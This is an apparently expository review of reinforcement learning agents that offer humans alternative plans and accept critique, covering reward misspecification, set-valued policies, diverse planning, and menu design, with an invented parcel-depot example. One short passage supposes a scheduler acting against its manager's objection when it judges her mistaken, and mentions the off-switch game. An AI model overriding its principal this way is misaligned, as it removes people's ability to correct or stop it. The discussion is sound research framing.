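# Reinforcement learning agents that propose alternative plans and accept human critique

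## Reward-maximising agents and agents that negotiate their plans

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from the consequences of their actions to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. Usually, a designer fixes the reward, and the agent, called a reward-maximising agent, computes the plan with the highest expected total reward and carries it out. A negotiable agent shows one or more candidate plans to its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, takes that person's critique, and plans again before acting. A critique can be a choice between plans, a veto, a correction to one step, a constraint, or a remark in plain words.

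The study of agents that negotiate their plans draws on reinforcement learning, decision theory, automated planning (the older branch of AI that builds sequences of actions to reach stated goals) and, since 2025, research on language-model agents. No single paper founded it. In the basic case, one agent negotiates with one person. The similar phrase "negotiable reinforcement learning" has a narrower meaning: a formalism for one agent that serves several people who disagree.

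### The decision problem

Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it by its states, actions, transition function, reward and discount factor. For a program that schedules a parcel depot's vans, a state is a full description of the situation at one moment: the time, the position of each van and the parcels still on board. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as sending a van down a particular road. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action, and so accounts for the chance of a traffic jam. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the vans got there. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, such as one point for every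 parcel that reaches its address within the promised hour. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state it may meet. The value of a policy π is its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards averaged over everything that chance might do:

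$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} r_{k+1} \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Here $r_{k+1}$ is the reward that follows step k. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Roijers and colleagues restate the classical theorem that, with a single reward that adds up over time, some optimal policy always names exactly one action for each state. A reward-maximising agent can therefore be optimal without offering anyone a choice. In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, Milani Fard and Pineau (2014) saw this as a practical obstacle in medicine, where doctors are reluctant to accept a system that dictates one treatment at every stage. They proposed set-valued policies, which permit several actions in a state and leave the choice to a person.

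### What the reward leaves out

Suppose the depot's reward counts only parcels delivered on time. Vans meet little traffic at night, so night driving earns points, and the reward deducts nothing for the noise outside people's bedrooms. This omission is easy to understand, because the depot's database records delivery times but not lost sleep.

Researchers call this misspecification, which *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines as a gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts nine faulty rewards across four environments by the kind of mistake. A designer may give the right things the wrong weights, use the wrong measure for the right concept (fuel burned as a stand-in for noise, in the depot's case), or measure over too small an area, such as the town centre only. Leaving noise out altogether is a cruder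 mistake, but such omissions are hard to avoid because every action has many effects, and according to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) a designer cannot practically write a penalty for each bad one. The problem has not gone away with better systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still assumes a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly, and an agent that optimises an approximation.

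In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. In their model, limited resources stop all of these attributes from rising together. They proved that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could still give up a little of an omitted attribute for a little more of an included one, so the state would not be final.

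Their main theorem is that optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's true utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer picked. The theorem applies when pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and when some attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough. In their example of a content recommendation system, the four things that matter are ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Optimising any two of them eventually left total utility lower than at the start.

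The harsher theorem concerns optimisation carried to its limit, so it doesn't carry over to a depot with a few dozen vans, which can make only so much noise. The milder theorem roughly does, because the scheduler will disturb the neighbours whenever doing so gets one more parcel delivered on time.

Even a small error in the reward can mislead an agent, and the error need not be an omission. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the reward gives slight credit for an intermediate stage on the way to the real goal. The policy with the highest average reward stays at that stage permanently, because trying for the goal would commit the agent to a very long time in a state with lower reward.

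### Why people cannot simply state the trade-off

A defender of reward maximisation could reply that noise should be included in the reward with the right weight. This reply rests on what Roijers and colleagues cite as Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. They grant that one can often find such a number in principle. For example, if a new train line would spoil a view, an economist could price the lost beauty by the fall in local house prices. But they object that this forces people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They add that decision analysts normally present the alternatives before asking for preferences.

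Weights are also hard to set because their effects are hard to predict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an operator who wants to double a plant's power output. Doubling the reward for power will not reliably do this, since the relation between weights and outcomes need not be linear. Engineers therefore guess the weights, run the agent and adjust them until the behaviour is acceptable, though it may still be far from the best possible. The guide cites two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable behaviour. The later one tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies, although a single machine is limited evidence.

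The difficulty of weighing every value against the others is older than reinforcement learning. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an official in charge of policy on inflation who begins by ranking every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings. The official then works out how much of each value is worth trading for the others, a calculation Lindblom called "prodigious". In his alternative, the official aims to keep prices level, considers a few other goals that complicate that aim, and disregards most of the rest.

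Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed psychological research showing that people often give systematically different answers when asked in ways that ought to be equivalent. This suggests that they often construct their preferences while answering. If so, the manager may have no existing weight for an engineer to find. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that people build preferences out of reasons and values, and that the resulting preferences may be incomplete. Someone may rank neither of two outcomes above the other without thinking them equal.

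However, Hoeffler and Ariely, in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe most researchers as holding a middle position, that people construct preferences in an unfamiliar domain and develop steadier ones with experience. A dispatcher with twenty years of experience with night rounds might write down a decent noise penalty at once. And if people's answers depend on how they are asked, they will also depend on which plans an agent shows them, so presenting concrete options isn't neutral either.

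### The loop

Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, described how NASA scientists and engineers negotiated plans during the first year of the Mars Exploration Rover mission. They met every Martian night to decide what a rover should do the next day. Textbook planning software requires a finished list of goals, but the scientists did not know at the outset what was achievable or how much each measurement was worth to them. They found out by proposing options and examining them. Rather than choose a whole plan, they usually picked out parts to keep or change, with demands of the form "keep these three activities, but do this one before 4pm". Smith argued that planning software should be part of this process from the beginning, rather than be given a clean set of goals at the end.

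Stripped of the rovers, the exchange is a loop of five steps.

1. The agent generates candidate plans from its current specification, meaning the reward, goals and constraints against which it plans.
2. It chooses a menu, the set of plans that the person will see together.
3. The person responds with a critique.
4. The agent updates the specification in the light of the critique.
5. The agent plans again and returns to the menu or, if the person has accepted a plan, acts.

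The loop assumes that people can judge a plan more easily than they can write one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly make a similar assumption, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. Plans are harder to judge than outcomes because their effects have not happened yet, and the person has to predict them from a timetable or a map.

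### The depot, with and without the loop

The following numbers are invented. The depot has 1,000 parcels to deliver, and one of its fastest roads runs past a boarding school.

A reward-maximising scheduler computes schedule A, which delivers 970 parcels on time and sends 40 vans past the school between 10pm and 6am. It dispatches the vans and receives a high reward, because its reward measures only on-time deliveries.

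A negotiable scheduler has the same reward as the reward-maximising scheduler, and its model doesn't represent noise either. It can still vary what the model does represent, such as hours and roads, so it offers the manager schedule A and two substantially different schedules.

| Schedule | Parcels on time | Vans past the school at night |
|---|---|---|
| A: fastest roads, all hours | 970 | 40 |
| B: half the night work moved to the evening | 940 | 15 |
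| C: no night driving | 890 | 0 |
| D: drawn up after the critique | 955 | 0 |

The manager sees only the first three. She looks at the map of A and writes "no vans by the school at night". She doesn't choose C, which would deliver 80 fewer parcels on time, and she doesn't object to night driving elsewhere. The scheduler turns her comment into a constraint that closes the school road from 10pm to 6am, then plans again. She accepts the new schedule, D, which sends the night vans along the ring road and delivers 955 parcels on time.

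D was not among the options offered, and she could not have asked for it by name. It scores 15 points below A under the original reward, so the reward-maximising scheduler would never have picked it. Adding a single penalty of more than 0.375 of a parcel for each van that passes the school at night would have put D ahead of A. But somebody would have had to think of the school beforehand and set the penalty high enough. A heavy penalty on all night driving, perhaps the more natural guess, would have pushed the scheduler towards C.

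Hayes and colleagues describe nearly the same discovery in another hypothetical case, a city's traffic control. The designers treat pollution as one objective. As in the depot case, a map of the proposed policies reveals something nobody had thought to list, here high pollution around a school. The designers then split the objective into overall pollution and pollution at sensitive places.

Offering a menu of plans can fail in two ways. If the three schedules had differed only in which driver took which van, the manager might have approved one without considering the road. And if the scheduler's states had not recorded roads, it would have had no way to represent her remark.

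### Three things a person can influence

The manager's sentence changed both the plan the agent carried out and its estimate of what she wanted. With a scheduler that learned nothing from her choice, ticking C for that one night would have changed only the plan, and A would have been at the top of the list again the next evening. Similarly, under the set-valued policies of Milani Fard and Pineau, a doctor chooses among permitted treatments, perhaps using something in the patient's record that the model lacks, and the model's reward stays the same.

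Leike and colleagues propose learning a reward from people's feedback and then training an agent to maximise it, which separates what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it. The feedback shapes the agent's estimate of what the person wants, but the person need never see a plan before the agent acts on it. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) requires even less from the person. Its agent treats the reward that its designer wrote as evidence about the true reward, assuming that the designer chose it because it produced good behaviour in the training environment. In other environments, the agent remains uncertain about the true reward.

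Whether the agent acts at all is a separate question. The manager might tell the scheduler to keep every van in the yard, which selects no schedule and may teach the scheduler very little. A scheduler could be excellent at learning her wishes and still send the vans out over her objection if it calculated that she was mistaken. The off-switch game is a small model of when an agent has reason to let a person stop it.

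In the interactive version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person checks at regular intervals what the robot has done and then keeps its objective, replaces it, or sends an OFF signal. If the robot may behave in the worst possible way, the person's best guarantee comes from sending OFF immediately, which gains nothing. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, the person can ensure steady improvement by always setting its objective to the attributes that currently matter most to them.

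A negotiable agent can still be a maximiser. The second scheduler maximised punctual parcels when it drew up D, subject to a closed road. Roijers and colleagues assume that whoever picks a plan from a set is applying some utility function, if only implicitly, and Hayes and colleagues keep the user's utility as the thing to maximise throughout. Reward-maximising agents also get revised, since engineers often rewrite rewards after watching an agent misbehave. The difference is that a reward-maximising agent takes the reward as final and commits as soon as it has computed the best plan, whereas a negotiable agent keeps the specification open until the person has seen what it leads to. An engineer at the first depot could add the school road to the reward the next morning, but by then 40 vans would have driven past the dormitory.

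## Generating several plans that are all good enough

An agent that computes only the best plan has no alternatives to offer. Asking it for the second-best plan rarely helps, because the two are often nearly identical. The second-best delivery schedule, for example, probably only swaps two parcels. To offer plans that differ meaningfully, the agent has to give up some reward and decide how much. Some methods let the person choose among a few permitted actions at every step, while others offer several complete plans at the start.

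### Permitting several actions in each state

A set-valued policy Π, which Milani Fard and Pineau called a non-deterministic policy, gives each state s a non-empty set Π(s) of permitted actions. Unlike a random policy, it does not fix the probability of each action, because nobody knows in advance which permitted action the doctor will choose.

This makes it hard to say what the policy is worth. Milani Fard and Pineau use the worst case:

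$$Q^{\Pi}(s,a) = \bar{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \min_{a' \in \Pi(s')} Q^{\Pi}(s',a')$$

Here $\bar{R}(s,a)$ is the average reward for action a in state s, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to state s′. The minimum selects the worst action that the policy permits in s′. Because the formula applies again at each later state, it assumes that the person makes the worst permitted choice at every later step. The worst-case value of a state, $V^{\Pi}(s)$, is the lowest Q among its permitted actions. Standard methods can compute it by solving the decision problem with the sign of every reward reversed and only the permitted actions allowed.

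A policy is near-optimal if its worst case stays within a margin ε of the best attainable value V*:

$$V^{\Pi}(s) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,V^{*}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

With ε at 0.05, the expected return never falls more than 5% below the optimum, whichever permitted actions the person picks. Permitting another action can lower the worst-case return but never raise it, so adding actions cannot repair a policy that already breaks this condition.

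### Freedom at one step uses up freedom at another

Suppose an agent faces two consecutive steps with the same three actions. A earns 10, B earns 9.5 and C earns 6. Without discounting, the optimum is 20. If the worst case must reach 19, the agent may offer A and B at both steps, because a person who takes B twice still gets 19. It can't offer C, since a single C limits the total to 16. If the worst case must reach 19.4, the agent may offer B at only one step, but it can be either one. So whether B is good enough at one step depends on what the agent permits at the other.

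That example sets a floor only for the total. Milani Fard and Pineau's condition is stricter because it applies in every state. A floor of 19.4 corresponds to an ε of 0.03, and at the second step, where only 10 points remain, the condition requires at least 9.7. B falls short of that, so the agent can offer B only at the first step.

With three such steps, the agent again has to choose where to allow B. The last step must offer only A. Either of the earlier steps can also offer B, but if both do, the worst case is 29, below the required 29.1. The problem therefore has two policies that satisfy the condition but would violate it if they allowed any more actions. Milani Fard and Pineau call such policies non-augmentable. Combining the two violates the condition because it allows B at both earlier steps.

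They proposed two algorithms for finding the policy that permits the most actions in total. One solves a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state-action pair gets a 1 if the policy permits it and a 0 if not, and the program maximises the number of 1s subject to the floor. A general-purpose solver may have to search every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pairs.

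The other algorithm starts from a "conservative" policy, which includes an action only if it would still be good enough when everything after it yields just 1 − ε of its best value. The algorithm then adds actions one at a time and abandons a line of search as soon as the condition fails. It can still take exponential time but can handle a few hundred pairs of states and actions.

Milani Fard and Pineau ran the search on data from a depression trial with more than 4,000 patients and 19 treatments. Their model described a patient by the stage of treatment and one of four bands of symptom severity, and it rewarded only remission. For patients in the mildest band at the second stage, the policy allowed one treatment at ε = 0.01, two at 0.015 and four at 0.02. They suggest showing doctors the whole table, so that a doctor could use a small ε when relying on the system and a larger one when relying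 on their own judgement.

### The web-navigation experiment

Trials with doctors are expensive, so Milani Fard and Pineau tested the idea with a game. Players had ten moves to visit as many Wikipedia pages containing a target word as they could. On each move, the player clicked a word on the current page. The system searched Wikipedia for that word together with a keyword from the page, then jumped to one of the top eight results at random.

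The researchers used 200,000 recorded moves to build a decision model of the game, with 20 topics as states and 20 groups of keywords as actions. Some players, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, played without help. Others saw highlighted words from a set-valued policy with an ε of 0.1. A computer player followed the model's optimal policy.

| Target word | Computer alone | Person alone | Person with hints | p-value, hints against no hints |
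|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

The figures are the average number of pages found. On the first three words, hints raised people's scores by 15% to 36%, and people with hints beat the model. On "animal", the model played worse than unaided people, and its hints made little difference.

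The evidence is suggestive but limited. The researchers tried seven words but collected enough data for only four, and the result for "military" would not be statistically significant after correcting for four tests. More importantly, no players received hints based on only the single best action, so the experiment shows that the advice helped but not that offering several actions was the reason. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) also studies restricted action sets, using a wildfire game.

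### Learning the sets without a model

Both of Milani Fard and Pineau's algorithms need a complete model of how states follow one another. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) showed how to learn the sets directly from experience.

Permitting every action whose optimal value is within the margin can lead to a plan that falls outside it, because optimal values assume that everyone acts optimally afterwards. In the three-step problem with a 3% margin, B has an optimal value of 29.5 at the first step and 19.5 at the second. These values exceed the floors of 29.1 and 19.4, so this method permits B at both steps, but a person who takes it twice ends up with 29, which is below the 29.1 floor. The conservative rule is too strict. At the first step it values B at 9.5 plus 97% of the remaining 20, which is 28.9, so it rejects B there. It also rejects B at both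 later steps, even though a plan that uses B once can total 29.5.

Tang and colleagues' "near-greedy" rule permits an action if its worst-case value under the set-valued policy is at least the required minimum. Because the policy and these values depend on each other, the algorithm approaches the answer gradually.

1. It estimates the optimal values by Q-learning, a standard method that adjusts its estimate of an action's value after every observed step.
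2. It then goes through experience to learn the worst-case values. After each step, it collects the actions in the next state whose current estimates reach the floor.
3. It moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward plus the discounted value of the worst action in that collection. If no action qualifies, it uses the best one available.

Tang and colleagues proved that this method converges to a unique answer if no state can recur and no reward is negative. One can then build the sets backwards from the end. In the three-step problem, this permits B at the second step but not at the first. Where states can recur, a policy that satisfies the rule may not exist. In experiments with such problems, the method usually converged when the margin was small but sometimes oscillated when the margin or the discount factor was large.

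They also applied it to the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The actions were 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and the reward depended only on survival. With a 5% margin, half of the states had more than one permitted treatment. By one statistical method, the resulting policy had an estimated value of 84.3, about 8% below the estimated optimum of 91.6. By another, its value was 89.7, about 3% below the optimum of 92.2. The guarantee does not cover this problem, and both estimates come from past records, since nobody treated patients with the policy.

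In some states, very high doses of both treatments counted as nearly equivalent to doing nothing, which is worrying if doctors are to choose from such sets. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that the outcome was similar either way. The result could also be an artefact of the records, in which mainly the sickest patients receive the highest doses. A reward that counts only survival cannot distinguish between heavy treatment and none when survival is similar, although the difference would matter to the patient's family.

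### Valuing a set by what people choose from it

The worst case can be too pessimistic, because a doctor who would never prescribe C loses little by seeing it on the list. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, value a set through a choice function δ, which gives the probability that the decision-maker picks each treatment from it:

$$V(C;\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\sum_{a \in C(X)} \delta(a \mid C(X), X)\,\mu(X,a)\right]$$

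X describes the patient, C(X) is the set offered for that patient, and μ(X, a) is the expected outcome of treatment a.

For a single step that offers A, B and C from the earlier example, the worst-case value is 6. If the person picks at random, the expected value is 8.5. If the next doctor chooses as past doctors did with the same three options, picking A four times out of five and B otherwise, it is 9.9. The expected utility of selection, a measure for choosing menus, counts only the option the person likes best and averages over what they might want.

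Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues can't observe the real choice function, so they approximate it with random choice and, separately, with past prescribing habits. The random version gives a lower bound on the true value as long as experts choose better than chance. The habit-based version is more realistic if doctors keep prescribing as before, but seeing a list might change what they prescribe.

Milani Fard and Pineau's margin allows treatments with slightly worse estimated outcomes. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues instead want to keep treatments when the data don't show which is better, a use that Milani Fard and Pineau had mentioned but left for future work. One of their methods computes a confidence interval for each treatment's outcome, finds the highest lower bound, and keeps every treatment whose upper bound reaches it. If the intervals were 8 to 11 for A, 7 to 9.5 for B and 4 to 7 for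 C, the method would keep A and B.

If the intervals are valid, the resulting set contains at least one best treatment with a chosen probability. This guarantee is weak, since a list of every treatment would also satisfy it. How informative the sets are depends on the statistical model used for the intervals. In a simulation with four treatments, treatments 1 and 2 were equally good for some patients, and treatment 3 was best for the rest. With a linear model, the method found exactly the right set for 81% of the first group and all of the second. With a random forest, which is more flexible, it did so for 31% and 18%, and its sets contained 2.64 treatments on average.

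A second method builds sets of options around the recommendations of any existing algorithm. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied it to 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation for in-vitro fertilisation, with six levels of hormone dose. As they narrowed the sets, high doses dropped out and middle doses remained. A clinician could then pick the lowest dose in the set to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries. The work covers single decisions, so allowing more options at one step can't reduce the number allowed at another.

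### Whole plans that differ in kind

Complete plans can show a person more than single actions can. Someone who chooses one action at a time sees only the current choice, and may have no useful objection to three similar doses or three parallel streets.

Menus of complete plans also make better use of the margin. In the two-step problem with a floor of 19.4, a menu can offer A then A, A then B, and B then A, because the person commits to one of them. A set-valued policy cannot allow all three without also allowing B twice. But the menu's guarantee covers each plan only as a whole. A person who starts on B then A and switches to A then B halfway takes B twice and gets 19, which is below the floor.

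In automated planning, this problem is called diverse planning. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) defines the task as finding k different plans whose costs all stay within a bound, and leaves the modeller to define "different". *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) describes two related tasks, finding the k best plans and finding every plan up to a given cost. Without a definition of "different", either list could fill up with trivial variants. In a further version, the modeller declares which plans are equivalent, and the planner needs to return only enough plans to represent each group of equivalent plans.

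Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, considered what to do when the planner knows nothing about the user's preferences. They kept the menu small, because computing even one plan can be costly and a person may be unable to inspect a long list. To make a small set useful, they spread it out, on the assumption that a person is less likely to rate very different plans equally. They measured the difference between plans in three ways:

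- **Actions.** This needs no knowledge of the problem beyond the plans themselves, and uses none.
- **States passed through.** This can compare plans written in different forms, but the planner has to simulate them.
- **Causal links**, meaning which action makes another possible. This captures the structure of a plan, but needs a theory of the domain.

These measures can give different results for the same pair of plans. Swapping the drivers on a depot schedule changes actions throughout the schedule but leaves the roads the same. Two other schedules may share most of their actions but differ in the one road the manager cares about.

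In reinforcement learning, the agent can learn several policies at once. DOMiNO, an agent described by Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, makes a set of policies as different as possible while each keeps at least a fraction α of the optimal value:

$$\max_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n} \text{Diversity}(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi^i} \ge \alpha V^{*} \text{ for every } i$$

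One policy pursues only the task reward, and its value serves as the estimate of the optimum. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) explains that, for every other policy, training puts more weight on the task while the policy is below the threshold and more on being different once it is above. DOMiNO compares policies by their average features of behaviour, such as the positions and speeds of a simulated body's joints, and gives each policy a bonus for moving away from its nearest neighbour.

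With α at 0.9, DOMiNO found ten ways for a simulated walker to stand, including on both legs, on either leg, with its legs spread, and while stamping. Lowering α allowed more variety. Zahavy and colleagues also tried combining task reward and diversity in a sum with fixed weights. When they tried different weights, the results jumped from all diversity and no quality to the opposite, with little in between.

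They then altered the walker or its surroundings, tried each of the ten policies ten times and kept the best. When the changes were large, the best policy earned about 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained only on the original reward. The experiment did not test how well people choose, because the policy was selected using trial runs, but it does show that an alternative can be valuable when the world differs from the agent's model.

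### Trade-offs between known objectives

If the agent knows several objectives but not their relative importance, it can offer plans that trade them off differently. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan dominates form the Pareto set. If the depot had recorded night-time noise near the school as well as parcels delivered on time, schedules A and D would form the Pareto set of the four. D dominates B and C because it delivers more parcels on time and is at least as quiet.

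Nguyen and colleagues assume that a user combines the objectives using weights that the planner has only partial information about. A business traveller, for instance, may care more about a flight's duration than its price but be unable to say how much more. The planner uses a probability distribution over the possible weights to search for a small set of plans that represents the best ones well.

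Choosing plans by a weighted sum of their scores can leave out some undominated plans. If three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives, none dominates another. But with weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme plans always scores at least 5, while the balanced plan always scores 4. A user who wants a reasonable minimum on both objectives might prefer the balanced plan.

### When the margin excludes the plan the person wants

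A Pareto set cannot account for an unrecorded objective. Brill (1979) pointed out in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that if a model leaves something out, the best plan may lie in the "inferior region", among the plans that are dominated according to the model. Suppose the depot had recorded parcels and fuel but not noise, and that D burned more fuel than A because the ring road is longer. A would then beat D on both recorded objectives, so the Pareto set would exclude D.

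Brill concluded that planners should use optimisation to generate alternatives and stimulate human creativity. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) added that there are often many solutions that are nearly equal on the issues in the model but drastically different in the decisions they involve, so some may be much better on the issues left out. In a report on planning wastewater treatment, Chang, Brill and Hopkins described the aim as finding alternatives that are "good and different".

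This works only if the plan the person wants is good enough by the recorded reward. If V is that reward and p is the wanted plan, the agent excludes p when

$$V(p) < (1-\epsilon)\,V^{*}$$

Meeting the unrecorded concern must not lower the recorded reward by more than a fraction ε of its best value. Schedule A delivers 970 parcels on time and D delivers 955, about 1.5% fewer, so a margin of 2% admits D. A margin of 1% sets the floor at 960.3 parcels, which excludes D whatever measure of diversity is used.

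Nobody knows in advance how much reward a plan must give up to satisfy the missing concern, so ε is hard to set. A wide margin admits more plans that are worse in every respect. A better optimiser can also push the wanted plan outside the margin, because the more the agent exploits what the reward omits, the further that plan falls below the highest-scoring one. If a better scheduler found a way to deliver 990 parcels by sending even more vans past the school, a 2% margin would put the floor at 970.2 and exclude D.

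Repeated proposal and critique makes this less serious. Once the manager's remark had ruled out the school road, D qualified for the new problem without any margin. The first menu doesn't have to contain the plan the person wants, as long as one of its plans prompts the right objection.

### Aiming for a target range

All of these methods except the confidence-interval sets and the Pareto set measure a plan against a maximum or a cost limit. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes agents that have no reward to maximise. The user supplies several metrics, which need not be things the user wants more of, and an "aspiration set" of acceptable expected totals. One example is a shopper who should buy ten oranges and apples, in any mixture, for at most one euro each.

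The agent uses a model of its environment to work out which totals it can achieve from each state. To keep this manageable with d metrics, it picks d + 1 reference policies and considers only mixtures of their totals. It then repeats the following steps until the task ends.

1. It selects several candidate actions and gives each its own target, by shifting the current target and shrinking it until it is attainable.
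2. It calculates probabilities for the candidates so that the average outcome stays inside the current target, and draws one at random.
3. It observes what happened and derives a new attainable target for the remaining steps.

If the model is correct, no state can recur, and some mixture of the reference policies can reach the aspiration set, the expected totals are certain to fall within that set. Usually, many policies can meet the aspiration, whereas few can reach a maximum. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to apply heuristic safety criteria that favour cautious actions.

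A person could also have this freedom, but the method would have to change. The guarantee depends on drawing actions with the calculated probabilities, so it would no longer hold if someone picked their favourite candidate, unless that candidate could meet the target alone. The guarantee also covers only averages, so a scheduler with a target of 900 punctual parcels could meet it by tossing a coin between a schedule that delivers 970 on time and one that delivers 830.

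A target range also doesn't account for a concern that the metrics leave out. If the range were 900 to 960 parcels, the scheduler would have no reason to choose schedule A, but it could still send 40 vans past the school.

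## Choosing which plans to show

A scheduler may be able to produce dozens of acceptable plans, but the depot manager will look at only a few. The plans with the highest estimated value often suit the same guess about what she wants, so if the scheduler shows only those and the guess is wrong, she may like none of them.

### The value of a menu

Suppose the depot has a new manager who, by the scheduler's estimate, is equally likely to care mostly about speed or mostly about cost. The scheduler can offer her three schedules.

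| Schedule | Value if she wants speed | Value if she wants low cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Cheap | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the scheduler has to choose alone, it should run the compromise, which is worth 7 either way. If it can show her two schedules, it should leave out the compromise and show the fast and cheap ones, because one of them will be worth 10 whatever she wants. Showing the two plans with the highest averages would pair the compromise with one of the others, and that pair is worth only 8.5 on average.

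Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, value a menu S by its expected utility of selection. For a person who always picks the plan they like best, this is

$$\text{EUS}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max_{p \in S} u(p; w)\right]$$

Here w is one possible set of wants, and u(p; w) is the value of plan p to a person with those wants. The average covers every set of wants the agent believes the person might have. A plan raises the average only if the person might prefer it to everything else on the menu, so this measure produces variety without a separate definition of "different". But like the Pareto set, it does not account for concerns missing from the agent's model.

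In an example that Viappiani and Boutilier take from earlier work, an agent recommends laptops to customers, half of whom care only about processor speed and half only about battery life. Of the four laptops, one is excellent in speed and very poor in battery life, one is the reverse, and two are moderate. Each moderate laptop has a higher expected value (0.55) than either extreme one (0.525). Yet of the six possible pairs, the two moderate laptops have the lowest value (0.6) and the two extreme ones have the highest (1).

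### Why the best menu is also the best question

The scheduler also learns something from the manager's choice. The expected value of information measures how much the answer should improve the agent's final decision:

$$\text{EVOI}(S) = \sum_{p \in S} P(p)\,\max_{q}\,\text{EU}(q \mid p) \;-\; \max_{q}\,\text{EU}(q)$$

P(p) is the probability that the person picks plan p, and EU(q | p) is the expected value of plan q given that choice. The maximum is over all plans, including those not on the menu. Showing the fast and cheap plans raises the value of the final decision from 7 to 10, so this menu is worth 3 as a question.

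Showing the fast schedule and the compromise is also worth 3 as a question, although it is worth only 8.5 as a menu. If a manager prefers the compromise to the fast schedule, she must want low cost, so the scheduler can then give her the cheap schedule, even though she hasn't seen it.

Viappiani and Boutilier proved that if people choose without error, the best menu of k plans to choose from is also the most informative. Designers then don't have to trade informative menus off against attractive ones, even though a menu can be informative without offering good plans.

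1. Take any menu and treat it as a question. For each plan the person might pick, find the plan that the agent would then recommend.
2. Put those recommendations on a new menu. In the example, fast and compromise become fast and cheap.
3. A person who chooses freely from the new menu does at least as well as they would have done with the agent's recommendation. The new menu is therefore worth at least as much to choose from as the old one was as a question.
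4. The agent can always carry out the plan the person picked, so no menu leads to a worse final decision when the agent uses it as a question.
5. If some question led to better decisions than the best menu, step 3 would turn it into a menu better than the best one, which is impossible.

The theorem covers only the choice of the next question. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, note that planning a whole series of questions is a sequential decision problem, and that systems commonly choose one question at a time instead. They also explain that an agent shouldn't simply ask whatever reduces its uncertainty most, because often only a small part of what it could learn affects the decision. For example, finding out which colour of van the manager likes would reduce the scheduler's uncertainty about her without changing any schedule.

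Both measures require a probability for each thing the person might want. Viappiani and Boutilier proved a similar equivalence for an agent that knows what the person might want but not how likely each possibility is. This agent tries to keep its worst-case regret low, where regret is the value lost by not following the best plan. In the example, the compromise has a worst-case regret of 3, while the menu of the fast and cheap plans has a worst-case regret of 0.

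### When people pick the wrong plan

People misread maps and misjudge plans. If the manager picks the wrong schedule from the fast-and-cheap menu with probability 0.2, the menu is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4. With an error probability of e, it is worth 10 − 8e, which falls to 7, the value of the compromise, when e reaches 0.375. From there up to 0.5 (a coin toss), asking her is worth nothing, because the scheduler would do at least as well by running the compromise whatever she answered.

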